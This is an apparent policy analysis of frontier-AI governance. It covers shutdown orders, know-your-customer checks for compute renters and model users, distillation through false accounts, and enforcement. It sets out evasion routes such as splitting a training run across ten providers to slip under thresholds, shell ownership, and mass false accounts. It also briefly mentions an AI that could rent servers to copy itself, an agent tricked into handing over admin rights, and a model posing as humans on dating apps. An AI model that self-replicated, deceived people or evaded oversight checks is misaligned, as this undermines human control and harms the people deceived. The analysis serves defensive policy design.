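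Officials should weigh the harm a shutdown would cause against the harm it might prevent. Suppose cutting off Cedar completely would probably cause two deaths in hospitals, while leaving it on carries a 1% chance of 500 deaths. The expected number of deaths from leaving it on is five, so officials should shut it down. If the chance is only 0.2%, the expected number is one, and a complete shutdown would do more harm than good. An order that keeps hospitals connected might be right in both cases, provided their use isn't the source of the danger. Officials will seldom have such exact numbers, but they could at least learn from a recent drill which services had no working backup. Customers need that backup anyway, because ordinary faults also take models offline.

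Finally, attackers could use the switch themselves. A criminal who could stop Cedar could blackmail Northfield, or disable the hospitals' software just before attacking them. Perez describes an agent that shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over administrative privileges to a stranger who had changed his display name to match the owner's. OpenAI's system creates a related risk, because anyone who can disable Control Room can halt the company's frontier research. That risk is reasonable when containing experimental models, but a dispatcher's emergency service shouldn't depend on a system that stops whenever its controller fails.

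Any company that runs a model on its own servers can already switch it off, so attackers could target that capability whether or not the law requires it. Under the Kill Switch Act, the Secretary orders the company to act and the company's staff carry out the order, so the government can't shut down the model remotely. This gives staff a chance to check that the order is genuine by calling a number they already hold.

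Requiring two people to approve a shutdown makes it harder for an attacker to order one but can also delay a legitimate order. If Northfield needs two particular executives, and each can be reached 90% of the time, it can act at once only 81% of the time, assuming their absences are unrelated. If any two of five such key holders can approve a shutdown, the figure rises to 99.95%, and an attacker still needs two keys. Northfield should include a forged order in some of its drills, because staff who have only practised obeying quickly may obey an attacker.

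## Verifying customers who rent computing power

Officials can enforce the other duties only against developers they know about. A developer that wants to stay unknown can skip every filing, but it still needs chips to train a frontier model, and a newcomer would normally have to rent them. The law can therefore require compute providers to ask who their customers are.

Customer checks don't cover companies that train in their own data centres, as Google, Meta and xAI do, but those companies are already well known as frontier developers. The checks are mainly useful for finding unknown developers and for refusing customers the law bars.

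### Egan and Heim's scheme

Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, adapted the idea from the rules that banks follow against money laundering. US cloud companies then had no duty to verify who was renting their AI chips. Suppose Larkmoor Labs, an invented company that no regulator knows, asks a provider for enough chips to perform 10^26 FLOP. Under the scheme, the provider would take these steps:

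1. It adds up the chip-hours Larkmoor uses, which it already records for billing, and converts them to FLOP. Egan and Heim would start with a threshold near the training compute of GPT-4, then the leading model, and review it regularly. Warnings at 50% and 80% would tell the provider that a customer is getting close.
2. Before Larkmoor reaches the threshold, the provider collects its proof of incorporation, registered address, tax number and lists of directors, and checks them against government registries. It also asks in general terms what the computing is for.
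3. It identifies the beneficial owners, meaning the people who control Larkmoor or own at least 25% of it, and takes their nationality, home address and identity number.
4. It compares all this with a "high-risk" profile written by the government, and reports a match. Warning signs include money of unclear origin, strong ties to a country of concern, and a request for far more compute than the leading models need.
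5. It refuses customers the law bars, and cuts Larkmoor off if the checks are incomplete when it reaches the threshold.

The provider then keeps watching for changes, such as usage that looks like training by a customer that said it would only run a finished model.

Egan and Heim thought this would burden few people. A customer spending tens of millions of dollars usually negotiates with a sales team, which already checks that the customer can pay. They also expected most customers to be either far below the threshold or above it. The count would include some harmless work, because developers may use two to four times as much compute on a project as the training itself takes. That seems acceptable when customers only have to answer questions.

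Renting also gives a government more control than selling does, because a provider can cut off a rented chip halfway through a training run, while nobody can recall an exported one. For that reason, Egan and Heim preferred checks to a complete ban on Chinese cloud customers. They feared that a ban would push those customers to other suppliers and that the United States would lose both business and information.

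### The Commerce Department's proposal of January 2024

The Commerce Department's draft rule covered many more customers, because it began as a measure against foreign hackers. In January 2021 President Trump signed *Taking Additional Steps to Address the National Emergency*, an order on their use of American cloud services. President Biden's 2023 order added duties on foreign resellers and AI training. The draft, reproduced in AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, had four main parts.

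Every US provider would have needed a written customer identification programme. The provider would first determine whether the customer and all its beneficial owners were "U.S. persons". If they were, the rule required nothing more. The provider would collect a foreign customer's name, address, means of payment, email address and telephone number, and verify the customer's identity before opening the account. It would also log the IP address and time of each access, and keep the records for two years after the account closed or was last used.

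Foreign resellers, which rent American computing power and rent it out again, would have had to run similar programmes. If a US provider knew that a reseller hadn't fixed a failing, it would have had 30 days to end the relationship.

Providers would also have had to report large training runs by foreign customers within 15 days. Each report would have given the expected number of operations, the start and end dates, the type of chip and the customer's precautions against theft of the weights. The draft left the technical threshold to later rules. It didn't cover runs by American customers, so providers wouldn't have had to tell the department about Larkmoor's run if the company and its owners were American.

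Finally, the Secretary of Commerce could have imposed "special measures" that banned or restricted accounts held by a particular foreign person or by customers in a whole country. But providers would have had 180 days to comply, so a 90-day training run that started right after the decision could have finished three months before the deadline.

The Department of Commerce (2024) estimated that checking one customer would take about 20 minutes and cost $39. Its estimate of the total ranged from $270,672 to $171.7 million a year, depending mostly on whether the rule applied to 25 firms or 1,837. The higher count includes every US telecommunications reseller, few of which probably rent out servers. The higher estimate may still be too low for the largest firms, because it assumes that each firm opens 1,000 foreign accounts a year, when four providers dominate the market. A provider that opened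 a million a year would spend $39 million on these checks. The department couldn't quantify the benefits.

The trade group i2Coalition (2024) objected that the definition of a covered service could include almost anything online that lets users enter information. That seems overstated, since the draft applied only to services that let customers run software they choose. But it did cover free trials and the cheapest virtual servers, whose customers have nothing to do with frontier AI. The think tank ITIF shared the goal of stopping foreign hackers but argued in *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024) that the proposed remedies would be ineffective.

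The consultation closed on 29 April 2024, and Digital Policy Alert's *User Identification Requirement in Rule to Implement AI Executive Order* lists no later step. The training reports lost their legal basis when Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025. The identity checks also rest on an order Trump issued in 2021, so the department could still finalize that part of the rule.

### California's clause on computing clusters

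California's vetoed SB 1047 would have applied to American and foreign customers alike. It defined a computing cluster as machines joined by a fast network with a combined peak of at least 10^20 operations per second. When a customer used enough of a cluster to train a model covered by the bill, the operator would have had to:

- record who the customer was, how it paid and what it wanted the computing for;
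- assess whether it intended to train a covered model;
- repeat these checks each time a returning customer used that much computing;
- keep records for seven years and show them to the attorney general on request;
- be able to shut down promptly whatever the customer was training or running.

The bill didn't say what time period to use when deciding whether computing power was "sufficient" to train a covered model. Almost any group of chips is sufficient if it runs long enough. A drafter could fix this by setting a number of operations within a fixed period, such as twelve months.

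The definition of a cluster left a larger gap. If each chip performs 10^15 operations per second, a cluster needs 100,000 chips to reach 10^20. An operator with 40,000 chips would not have had to check any customer, even one who rented every chip for three months.

### Splitting a run among ten providers

Larkmoor wants to perform 10^26 FLOP in 90 days. With the chips assumed in the earlier cost estimate (10^15 operations per second at 40% utilisation), it needs about 32,000 of them. Their combined peak is 3.2 × 10^19 operations per second, a third of the level at which Biden's 2023 order required the owner of a cluster to report it. The same run on 100,000 chips would take 29 days and reach that level. A run of this size can therefore stay below the cluster threshold if it uses fewer chips for longer.

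Larkmoor can make itself still less visible by dividing the work:

| | One provider | Each of ten providers |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | 32,000 | 3,200 |
| Combined peak (FLOP per second) | 3.2 × 10^19 | 3.2 × 10^18 |
| Total over 90 days (FLOP) | 10^26 | 10^25 |
| Bill at $2 a chip-hour | $139 million | $13.9 million |
| Share of a 10^26 threshold | 100% | 10% |

If the scheme's threshold were 10^26 FLOP, splitting the run equally among three providers would be enough to keep any of them from getting even the 50% warning, since each would see only a third of the run.

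How much a training run slows down when it is split across sites depends on how often the sites have to exchange updates to the model's weights. Suppose the model has 5 × 10^11 weights, so that one set of updates takes up a terabyte, and the run consists of a million steps of about eight seconds each. Over a 100-gigabit line, a site takes 80 seconds to send its updates and another 80 to receive the combined result. Exchanging updates after every step would make the run more than 20 times as long.

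Developers have found ways to reduce this delay. DiLoCo, a method that Google DeepMind published in 2023, let sites train separately for about 500 steps between exchanges, although the tests used small models. Larkmoor would then lose 160 seconds in every 65 minutes, or about 4%. If less frequent exchanges also meant 10% more training, which is only a guess, the bill would rise from $139 million to about $159 million. An extra $20 million would bother a business but would hardly matter to a government that wanted a secret model. Larkmoor would also have to protect ten sites against theft instead of one.

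It could even use the ten providers in turn, renting all 32,000 chips from each for nine days. Moving a saved copy of the run, perhaps seven terabytes, would take about ten minutes each time. Finding ten providers with that many chips free on the right dates would be the hard part. Each provider would still see only 10^25 FLOP in total, so a drafter should set a second threshold for the number of chips a customer uses at once.

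Lowering the main threshold to 10^25 FLOP would catch the ten-way split but not a twenty-way one. Egan and Heim would also let providers compare customers. Competitors that share customer lists may break antitrust law, but US authorities have said that properly designed sharing of information about cyber threats is unlikely to, and Congress could also protect the sharing of customer lists. Private set intersection lets two companies find the names that appear on both their lists without revealing the rest. It would find Larkmoor only if Larkmoor gave both providers the same name or the same owner's name. The providers could also compare traffic, since ten customers that each send out a terabyte at the same moments, every 65 minutes, are probably one customer.

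### The November 2026 rule on remote access

Only one of these federal and state measures is in force, and it is narrower in purpose and much stricter than the others. Since 2009 the Commerce Department had held that renting out computing power wasn't an export, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company that couldn't import an advanced American chip could therefore rent the use of one in, say, a Malaysian data centre. On 19 November 2026 the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) closed much of that gap with a new rule. BIS (2026) says the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote it.

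Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes a rule under which anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers advanced AI chips needs a licence if they know the chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to certain companies. These are companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The rule also covers later changes of use, so a data centre can't buy chips for European customers and then use them for Chinese customers.

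"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it handles. A chip that performs 10^15 operations per second on 16-bit numbers scores 16,000, so the limit is 750 such chips, which would take more than ten years to perform 10^26 FLOP. If Larkmoor were Chinese, its share at each of the ten providers would be over four times the limit, and it would have to spread its run over 43 separate data centres to stay under the limit. It might still exceed it, because the rule adds together "linked data centers" that share work over a network, and a split training run arguably links them.

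Data centres will need something like a customer identification programme, although the rule doesn't require one. Under US export law, "knowledge" includes awareness that something is highly probable, so a chip seller can't protect itself by not asking. It has to ask the data centre about its customers, and the data centre has to ask those customers about their parent companies. Data centres that already served such customers above the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions".

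The rule does little, though, to identify unknown frontier developers. It depends on where a customer comes from, not what it trains, so a company like Larkmoor from Canada or India could rent 32,000 chips without triggering it. The rule is also aimed at data centres abroad. Because it works through the export and transfer of chips, it appears not to cover a Chinese company that rents chips inside the United States. The unfinished 2024 proposal would have covered that case.

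### Hidden owners and resellers

A customer that expects to fail a check can set up a company that will pass. Suppose five foreign investors each own 20% of the company. None reaches the 25% that makes someone a beneficial owner, so the provider has to find out who controls the company, and the investors may have hired a local director to sign everything. Egan and Heim hoped that a federal duty on companies to report their owners, which began in January 2024, would help, but the Treasury Department exempted American companies in March 2025.

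The test in the November rule is instead based on the customer's headquarters and ultimate parent. This covers subsidiaries, which had also become a problem in chip sales. Quartz (2026) reported that Chinese AI companies may have obtained advanced processors without the required licences through subsidiaries in countries such as Malaysia. In May 2026, BIS reminded exporters that whether they need a licence depends on where the parent is headquartered. But a Singapore company owned by several Chinese individuals has no parent company, so it may pass the test.

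Resellers make it harder for a provider to identify who is using its chips. If Larkmoor rents through a firm in Dubai, the American provider sees a large customer with a good explanation for its size. The 2024 proposal would have relied on the Dubai firm to identify Larkmoor honestly, but usage patterns give the provider some independent evidence. Hundreds of small clients produce uneven, unconnected use, whereas 32,000 chips that start, stop and exchange data together are probably being used by one client. The provider could then ask the reseller for that client's name and suspend the reseller if it refused.

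Egan and Heim suggest that government investigators could look into some customers directly, because so few rent chips on this scale. This is probably the best way to detect a well-made shell company, since officials have intelligence and tax records that cloud companies don't.

### Recognising training without reading the data

A customer training a new model can claim to be running a finished one. The provider usually can't inspect the work, because contracts forbid it and some services encrypt customers' data even while the chips are processing it. But the provider can see the overall pattern of use, and Egan and Heim think this is enough to decide which customers to question.

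A test that detects large training runs is not enough on its own to decide which customers to cut off. Suppose a provider has 200 customers with thousands of chips each, and ten of them are training large models. A test that detects 90% of training runs and wrongly flags 10% of everything else will flag nine of the ten, along with 19 customers who aren't training large models. Reinforcement learning makes such a test less reliable, because the model spends much of that stage producing answers, which looks like ordinary use. The provider should therefore ask flagged customers about their use, and check more closely if the answer is poor.

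### Privacy and business lost to foreign clouds

Although the 2024 proposal focused on foreigners, it would also have reduced Americans' privacy, because a provider can't tell who is foreign without asking every customer for some information. The records would also have become a target for thieves. A scheme limited to customers near a frontier threshold avoids most of these privacy risks, because it collects details about perhaps a few dozen companies and their owners.

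But a high threshold misses customers who need far less computing. Thieves could run a compressed copy of a stolen frontier model on two rented servers. An AI model that rents computers to copy itself would also fall far below the threshold. Egan and Heim mention this second case and want providers to confirm that each customer is a real legal entity. They suggest a light identity check for all cloud customers and a thorough one above the threshold. The light check would stop only careless thieves, since competent ones would use someone else's identity.

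Cloud companies worry that customers who value secrecy will move to providers abroad. Egan and Heim accept that this could happen if the United States acted alone for long, and that it could weaken the country's lead in computing. The cost of the check is unlikely to drive anyone away. Even 100 hours of a lawyer's time, at the Commerce Department's rate of $157 an hour, would add about 0.01% to Larkmoor's bill of $139 million. Customers might leave, though, if they fear that a government will see their plans or cut them off. But foreign providers mostly need American chips too, so the United States can attach conditions to the chips that apply wherever the data centre is. It already does this for some direct sales. Under a January 2026 rule, exporters that want case-by-case review when selling chips such as Nvidia's H200 to China must show that they have customer checks and safeguards on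 remote access, according to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*.

### What customer checks cost and catch in banking

Banks have checked customers for decades, at great expense. Egan and Heim cite an estimate that US financial institutions spent $40.7 billion on compliance with financial crime rules in 2022, and that institutions worldwide spent $274.1 billion. The figures come from LexisNexis Risk Solutions, which sells compliance services, and cover much more than identity checks. The 2024 federal budget gave the Treasury office that enforces the rules $229 million, less than 1% of the 2022 estimate for US institutions.

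The US rules achieved little for more than a decade because regulators didn't enforce the reporting duty and most banks ignored it. Reports rose sharply after the Bank of Boston received a $500,000 penalty in 1985. Banks had to report cash transactions above $10,000, so customers broke larger sums into smaller deposits, much as Larkmoor breaks up its training run. Congress eventually made this "structuring" a crime in itself. A law on computing power could likewise make it a crime to split a training run to avoid the checks, so prosecutors wouldn't have to prove that the model was dangerous.

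The penalties in the 2024 proposal would have been large enough for providers to take seriously. The maximum was $250,000 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever was higher, which would be $278 million for Larkmoor's whole run.

There is less evidence on what the banks' checks catch. The United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime estimated in 2011 that authorities seize or freeze less than 1% of the criminal money that passes through the financial system. This figure understates the value of the checks, which also deter some criminals and leave records that help investigators later, but the return is still poor for such spending.

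Compute providers have an easier task than banks in one respect. A bank has to find suspicious payments among billions of ordinary ones, but few customers need the thousands of chips that a frontier training run occupies for weeks. A provider could spend $50,000 investigating each customer that approached 10^25 FLOP and add less than 0.4% to a $13.9 million bill. However, a single miss is more serious for a provider, because one launderer is a tiny part of a bank's problem, while one training run could produce the model that the scheme was meant to find.

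## Verifying customers who use the models

People who could misuse a frontier model can open an account with its developer or use an application that someone else has built on it, though most of them will never rent enough chips to train one. A developer can ask for more proof of identity for access to more dangerous abilities.

### Four levels of proof

| What the customer provides | What it establishes | What it might open |
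|---|---|---|
| Email address and payment card | Someone can receive messages and pay | Ordinary conversation, writing and everyday programming |
| Business name, address and registration number | The company exists | Heavy use through the API |
| Government identity document, often with a live selfie | A real person is present and matches the document | Defensive security work, such as analysing malicious software |
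| Proof of an institution's work, its purpose and its own controls | The institution has a reason to ask and can supervise its staff | Building attack tools for authorised tests; professional biology |

Business registration is limited proof of who a customer is, because in most US states anyone can set up a company online for a few hundred dollars. Developers therefore tend to ask for an identity document too. According to *Identity verification on Claude*, Anthropic asks a company's representative for the company's details and a physical passport, driver's licence or national identity card. It does not accept photocopies, student cards or digital IDs. A contractor, Persona, collects and holds the ID images.

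OpenAI introduced a similar check in April 2025 for organisations that wanted its latest models through the API. The analyst Avivah Litan pointed out in IT Brew's *OpenAI's API verification for orgs a first step, say analysts* (2025) that the check verified the organisation, not each user. If 500 employees share a company's access, OpenAI may have checked only one of them.

### Schemes for security and biology customers

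OpenAI and Anthropic use the higher levels mainly to decide who may use a model with some safeguards relaxed. OpenAI launched its cybersecurity scheme in February 2026 with automated identity checks and added tiers later, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*. OpenAI now calls the tiers Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* has had three tiers since October. OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* accepts only organisations.

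| Tier | Who can join | Main evidence | What it opens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Defense | Organisations and individuals | Identity or business check; description of the work | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming flaws |
| Anthropic, Red Team | Organisations, up to 75 users | Track record in security testing; background checks on staff | Authorised break-in tests and the tools for them |
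| Anthropic, Specialized | Organisations, up to 25 users | Authority to test critical systems; review with the US government | Tests of power grids, flight systems and bank transfers |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Organisations and individuals | Identity check; individuals also need a physical security key | Fewer refusals from GPT-6 Sol and Luna |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Approved organisations | Review of the organisation | Fewer refusals from the stronger Astra model; specialised cyber models |
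| OpenAI, biology | Organisations | Identity, affiliation and a purpose that fits the institution's mission | Life sciences work with its main models |

Approved customers must meet further conditions. Anthropic normally keeps data on how they use the models to look for misuse, and it forbids some activities in every tier, including extortion and denial-of-service attacks. OpenAI's biology customers must report suspected misuse within 24 hours. They must also cover third parties' claims if anyone uses their access in breach of the terms, which gives a university a financial reason to supervise its laboratories.

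The strongest biology models are harder to access. OpenAI released GPT-Rosalind, its life sciences research model, only to selected enterprise customers, according to Axios' *OpenAI launches new AI model for life sciences research* (2026). Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists* says that its Fable models block professional biology and drug development queries altogether. The company is working with the US government on a scheme that would give life scientists access to its Mythos-class models instead.

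It seems reasonable to bar individuals from using the models for biology while letting them use the models for defensive security work. Unpaid volunteers maintain much of the world's software and need to find its flaws before criminals do, but few people have a good reason to do advanced work on pathogens outside an institution.

### A duty to identify and a duty to monitor

A legislature could require developers to verify their customers' identities, monitor for signs of misuse, or both. Suppose a hospital's security engineer passes every identity check at Northfield AI, the invented developer, and then uses its Cedar model to break into a former employer's network. Of the two measures, only monitoring would reveal the misuse. But if Northfield catches a user it knows only by an email address, that person can return the same afternoon with a new address.

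California's and New York's laws don't expressly require developers to identify their models' users, but both require large developers to follow their own safety frameworks. A promise in a framework to check every biology customer therefore becomes enforceable. The EU code's possible safeguards include limiting access to vetted users and monitoring a model's inputs and outputs. The suspension clause in the AI Kill Switch Act depends on some monitoring but doesn't require the company to know users' names.

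Official advice also leans towards monitoring. In September 2026 three US agencies, the NSA, CISA and the FBI, published an advisory on Chinese companies' distillation of American models. It recommends three immediate actions: detecting suspicious use, subtly altering the answers that suspected distillers receive, and sharing intelligence. PYMNTS's *Google Warns Against Thieves Using APIs to Clone AI Models* reports that Google's threat analysts also advise companies that sell access to models to monitor their APIs.

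A drafter could require developers to identify customers only before removing a safeguard for them. Northfield would still have to monitor everyone to some degree, but it would need a customer's verified name and purpose only before relaxing a filter on a listed ability. The companies' own schemes work roughly this way, and the approach has a statistical advantage over checking everybody.

### What a check finds among ten million accounts

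Northfield has 10 million accounts, of which 100 (one in 100,000) belong to dangerous people. It develops a check, perhaps combining identity records with patterns of use, that flags 90% of the dangerous accounts and 1% of the rest. The check flags 90 dangerous accounts and 99,999 innocent ones, so only about one flagged account in 1,100 is dangerous. If an employee spends ten minutes on each flagged account, the review takes almost 16,700 hours, which is more than a year's work for nine people.

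Catching all 100 dangerous accounts instead of 90 would barely raise the share of flagged accounts that are dangerous. Wrongly flagging only 0.1% of innocent accounts would raise it much more, but Northfield would still flag about 10,000 innocent customers.

Now suppose Northfield checks only accounts that ask for a few sensitive abilities, such as writing working attacks on software. It receives 20,000 requests, including some from 80 of the 100 dangerous users, because they want those abilities.

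| | All accounts | Sensitive abilities only |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts checked | 10,000,000 | 20,000 |
| Dangerous accounts among them | 100 | 80 |
| Dangerous accounts flagged | 90 | 72 |
| Innocent accounts flagged | 99,999 | 199 |
| Share of flagged accounts that are dangerous | 0.09% | 27% |

Northfield finds 18 fewer dangerous users but flags about one five-hundredth as many innocent ones. It could now spend two hours on each case and finish in about 540 hours.

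The improvement in accuracy depends on dangerous people being much more common among the applicants than elsewhere. If they were just as rare among the applicants, Northfield would expect 0.2 dangerous accounts among the 20,000. Nearly every flag would still be wrong, and the only benefit would be inconveniencing fewer people.

The check also wrongly approves eight dangerous applicants. These mistakes are worse than usual because Northfield relaxes its filters for approved customers, which is a good reason to keep monitoring customers after approval. The other 20 dangerous users never apply, so the ordinary filters have to stop them.

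Even when the error rate is low, a customer who sends many harmless requests may have one blocked by mistake. Anthropic reported in October that its safeguards against distillation could block harmless requests in fewer than 0.1% of cases, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026). If the rate were exactly 0.1% and the errors were independent, a customer who sent 1,000 harmless requests would have a 63% chance of at least one block (1 − 0.999^1000). A developer therefore shouldn't ban anyone for a single blocked request. It could instead ask for an identity document, which an innocent customer can usually provide.

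### Distillation through false accounts

The distillation campaigns that developers reported in 2026 are the best public evidence of how account checks fail. Anthropic doesn't sell access to its Claude models in China, yet it attributes campaigns of this size to Chinese laboratories:

| Disclosed | Laboratory | False accounts | Exchanges with Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax | About 24,000 | Over 16 million |
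| June | Alibaba, 22 April to 5 June | More than 25,000 | 28.8 million |
| September | Alibaba, May to July | More than 3,500 at the daily peak | Over 151 million |
| September | Moonshot, one ten-day period | 5,380 | Almost 300,000 |
| September | Xiaomi, 20 days in March and April | More than 1,500 | Over 400,000 |

The February figures come from Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) and the September figures from its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026). The June figures come from a letter to US lawmakers described in Uren's *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (2026). The two Alibaba periods overlap, so adding their figures together could count some activity twice. Anthropic has a commercial interest in these accusations, but the US agencies broadly support them in their advisory and say that other American developers were also targets.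 China's Ministry of Commerce called the US claims "groundless and legally unsound", according to EconoTimes.

The June figures average about 1,150 exchanges per account over 45 days, or 26 a day. A programmer could easily send more than that, so many of these accounts may have looked ordinary on their own. Anthropic says the campaigns stood out because large numbers of accounts sent similar requests aimed at the same few abilities. One network of resellers managed more than 20,000 false accounts at once, and when Anthropic banned one account, another replaced it. Anthropic now tries to trace suspicious accounts to the organisation behind them.

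Stricter identity checks would raise the price of each false account, but probably not by enough to stop a large company. If checks added $100 per account, 25,000 accounts would cost an extra $2.5 million, which is little compared with the $139 million that a frontier training run can cost.

Changing what the model outputs seems to work better. Claude now summarises its reasoning instead of showing it in full, which makes its answers less useful for training another model, and Anthropic has added filters that detect extraction attempts. Anthropic said in October that, in early results, its safeguards had cut the data distillers could collect by 90% to 99%.

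Restricting access may help too. In September Anthropic said it had seen no distillation attempts against Mythos 5, which the public can't use. It also said that staff at Zhipu, which makes the GLM models, had given up on extracting Fable's hacking skills and switched to an older Claude model and a rival American developer's model because they thought those had weaker safeguards. That is an argument for a legal duty on every frontier developer, since one company's precautions can shift distillation attempts to another company's models.

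### Stolen keys, resellers and agents

A thief who steals a verified customer's credentials can use the model as that customer. Anthropic describes criminals who stole a company's API key and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations. Replacing API keys every seven days, as Anthropic's Defense tier requires, would have ended this sooner unless the thieves could also steal the new ones. OpenAI asks individuals in its Daybreak scheme to use a physical security key, which a thief can't copy remotely.

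Many people use a model through someone else's application, so the model's developer has no account for them. One China-based studio ran more than 20 dating apps on which Claude played the part of human users. In two weeks in April 2026, over 4,700 invented personas talked to at least 25,000 people. Individual conversations looked like those on an ordinary companionship app, so asking the studio about its purpose would have helped only if somebody had compared the answer with how the apps worked as a whole.

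Users sometimes don't know which model is answering them. According to Anthropic, Moonshot secretly passed its own customers' requests to Claude. It says one user, probably linked to the Chinese military, was analysing surveillance data about one person and believed the model was Moonshot's Kimi. No identity check at Anthropic could have reached this user, who had never tried to become its customer.

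Anthropic limits what intermediaries can pass on to their customers. A security firm in its programme needs separate approval to serve clients. The firm's staff may use Claude and deliver finished work, or the firm may sell a defensive product in which customers can't direct the model or see its raw output. Anthropic doesn't yet accept products that let customers write their own prompts. A law could make such products possible by requiring the application's owner to verify anyone who wants to use a sensitive ability, and by letting the developer inspect those records. Dishonest resellers would ignore the rule, so the developer would still have to watch for traffic that doesn't fit a reseller's stated business.

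AI agents raise a different problem because they have no identity documents and may work for months after a person has signed in. The developer can still link each agent to someone accountable. Anthropic's Defense tier will stop accepting long-lived API keys on 15 December 2026. The company recommends that a program prove which approved organisation's computers it runs on and then receive a credential that soon expires. This identifies the organisation but not who gave the agent its instructions. A cap of 75 approved users also doesn't by itself limit how many agents those users run. The customer should have to record who started each agent, and the developer should set a separate limit on the total volume of sensitive work.

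### Nationality, location and people without institutions

A developer can estimate where a connection comes from, but location is weak evidence of nationality, since a French engineer may work in Texas and an American in Shanghai. Many identity documents don't prove citizenship either, including the American driver's licences that Anthropic accepts. Anthropic therefore had to cut off everyone when the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from two of its models in June 2026. Even a passport check would wrongly exclude many permanent residents of the United States, whom export rules normally treat like citizens. Drafters should specify whether a restriction depends on location, nationality or who owns the customer's employer, and allow time to collect the evidence.

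Checks at the highest level exclude skilled people who lack the required paperwork. A small security-testing firm without a recognised accreditation can join Anthropic's Red Team tier only if it has been registered for at least a year, has two certified testers and provides other evidence. A tester who works alone can't join, however skilled. OpenAI doesn't offer Daybreak in every region, and its support staff can't override a failed verification. For biology, OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* concedes that the standard safeguards can create "high friction" for some researchers with beneficial aims.

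An institution's name is an imperfect guide to risk. Anthropic looked at 30 days of activity associated with institutions of hostile states and found about 35 research projects. Most were ordinary civilian science, but some had notable potential for harm.

Shutting out harmless people also weakens security. According to Uren, students, professors and programmers in China are among those who buy access to Claude from grey-market resellers. Their payments help sustain the resellers that distillers use, and their traffic makes distillation harder to spot. Developers can't solve this without opening the Chinese market, but they can avoid creating similar demand elsewhere. For instance, a university could sponsor an independent researcher and supervise the work, and a developer could have a person review each refusal within two weeks.

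### Privacy and anonymous speech

People ask chatbots about illnesses, debts, abusive partners and their employers' misconduct. If a developer verifies every user and keeps every prompt, it can link these questions to a name, and so can anyone who obtains the records by theft or court order. In October 2025 the chat platform Discord said that hackers might have obtained the identity photos of about 70,000 users from a contractor. In the earlier example, Northfield would be responsible for 10 million such records if it checked everyone, and 20,000 if it checked only people who wanted sensitive abilities.

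Anthropic says it doesn't train models on identity data or copy the images to its own systems, though it can view them through its contractor, Persona, and must answer valid legal demands. A law could go further and require the contractor to delete the images after a short appeal period, keeping only the result of the check. Some digital driver's licences can confirm a single fact, such as the holder's age, without revealing the rest. Anthropic doesn't currently accept digital IDs, so its customers have to show the whole document.

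A company can choose to ask customers for identity documents, but a US law requiring this would have to satisfy the First Amendment. In *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995), the Supreme Court struck down a ban on anonymous campaign leaflets. The right to anonymity has limits, however, and in *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025) the Court upheld a Texas law that makes pornographic websites verify their visitors' ages. A requirement to show a passport before asking a chatbot about politics would be hard to defend, but one limited to people who wanted help building working cyberattacks would stand a much better chance, especially if the statute listed the model abilities that require a check and didn't let officials add to the list freely.

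### Models that need no account

Customer checks on closed models work only while open-weight models lack the same capabilities. Epoch AI estimated in October that open models were about half a year behind in cyber capability. If that gap holds, checking who uses a new model's hacking capabilities gives defenders about six months to find and fix flaws before attackers can get similar help without an account. Distillation could shorten that period, because a laboratory can train its own model on answers from another laboratory's model and then publish the weights.

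Half a year is useful in cybersecurity, where companies can often repair a flaw within days of learning about it. It is less useful in biology, because developing a vaccine and giving it to enough people usually takes more than six months. Checks on biology customers will therefore achieve little in the long run unless developers of open-weight models also keep the most dangerous biological abilities out of the models they publish.

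## Enforcing the duties across jurisdictions

A developer that breaches any of these duties risks a penalty only if someone with the power to act finds out. Anyone can compare a developer's published framework with its system card, as The Midas Project did with OpenAI's, but the documents won't show what the developer left out. To find omissions, officials need inspectors, auditors, employees willing to talk, or a court that can compel answers.

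### The offices in California, New York and Brussels

| | California | New York | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Receives reports | Cal OES | DIGIT, in the Department of Financial Services | The Commission's AI Office |
| Penalises developers | Attorney general, through a court | Attorney general, through a court; DIGIT, for registration failures and unpaid fees | Commission, subject to review by the EU's Court of Justice |
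| Can test a model itself | No express power | No express power | Yes, and can ask for source code |
| Known staff | At least one AI specialist | DIGIT's first full-time hire came in September 2026 | More than 125 in 2025 |
| Funding | State budget | Fees from large developers | EU budget |

The European Commission has by far the strongest enforcement powers. Since August 2026 it has been able to demand documents, test general-purpose models, and fine developers that refuse access or give false answers. The AI Office's staff count overstates its enforcement capacity, though, because the office also funds research and promotes the industry.

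In New York, DIGIT handles registration and incident reports and will also publish annual reports on frontier safety and recommend changes to the law, according to Spangler. ASSET, a new unit under the attorney general, handles court cases and was still hiring in mid-November. According to EconoTimes, every frontier developer must report critical safety incidents, but the attorney general's power to sue covers only large ones. California's penalty clause also covers only large developers. A start-up with no revenue could therefore train a model above 10^26 FLOP, hide a serious incident and face no penalty under either law, although prosecutors might find another statute to use.

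### Whistleblowers

Employees often know about a problem long before officials do. OpenAI's staff knew about dozens of incidents that the company hadn't disclosed. California bars frontier developers from punishing an employee who tells the attorney general, a federal authority or a suitable manager about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and give employees who use it monthly updates on the company's response.

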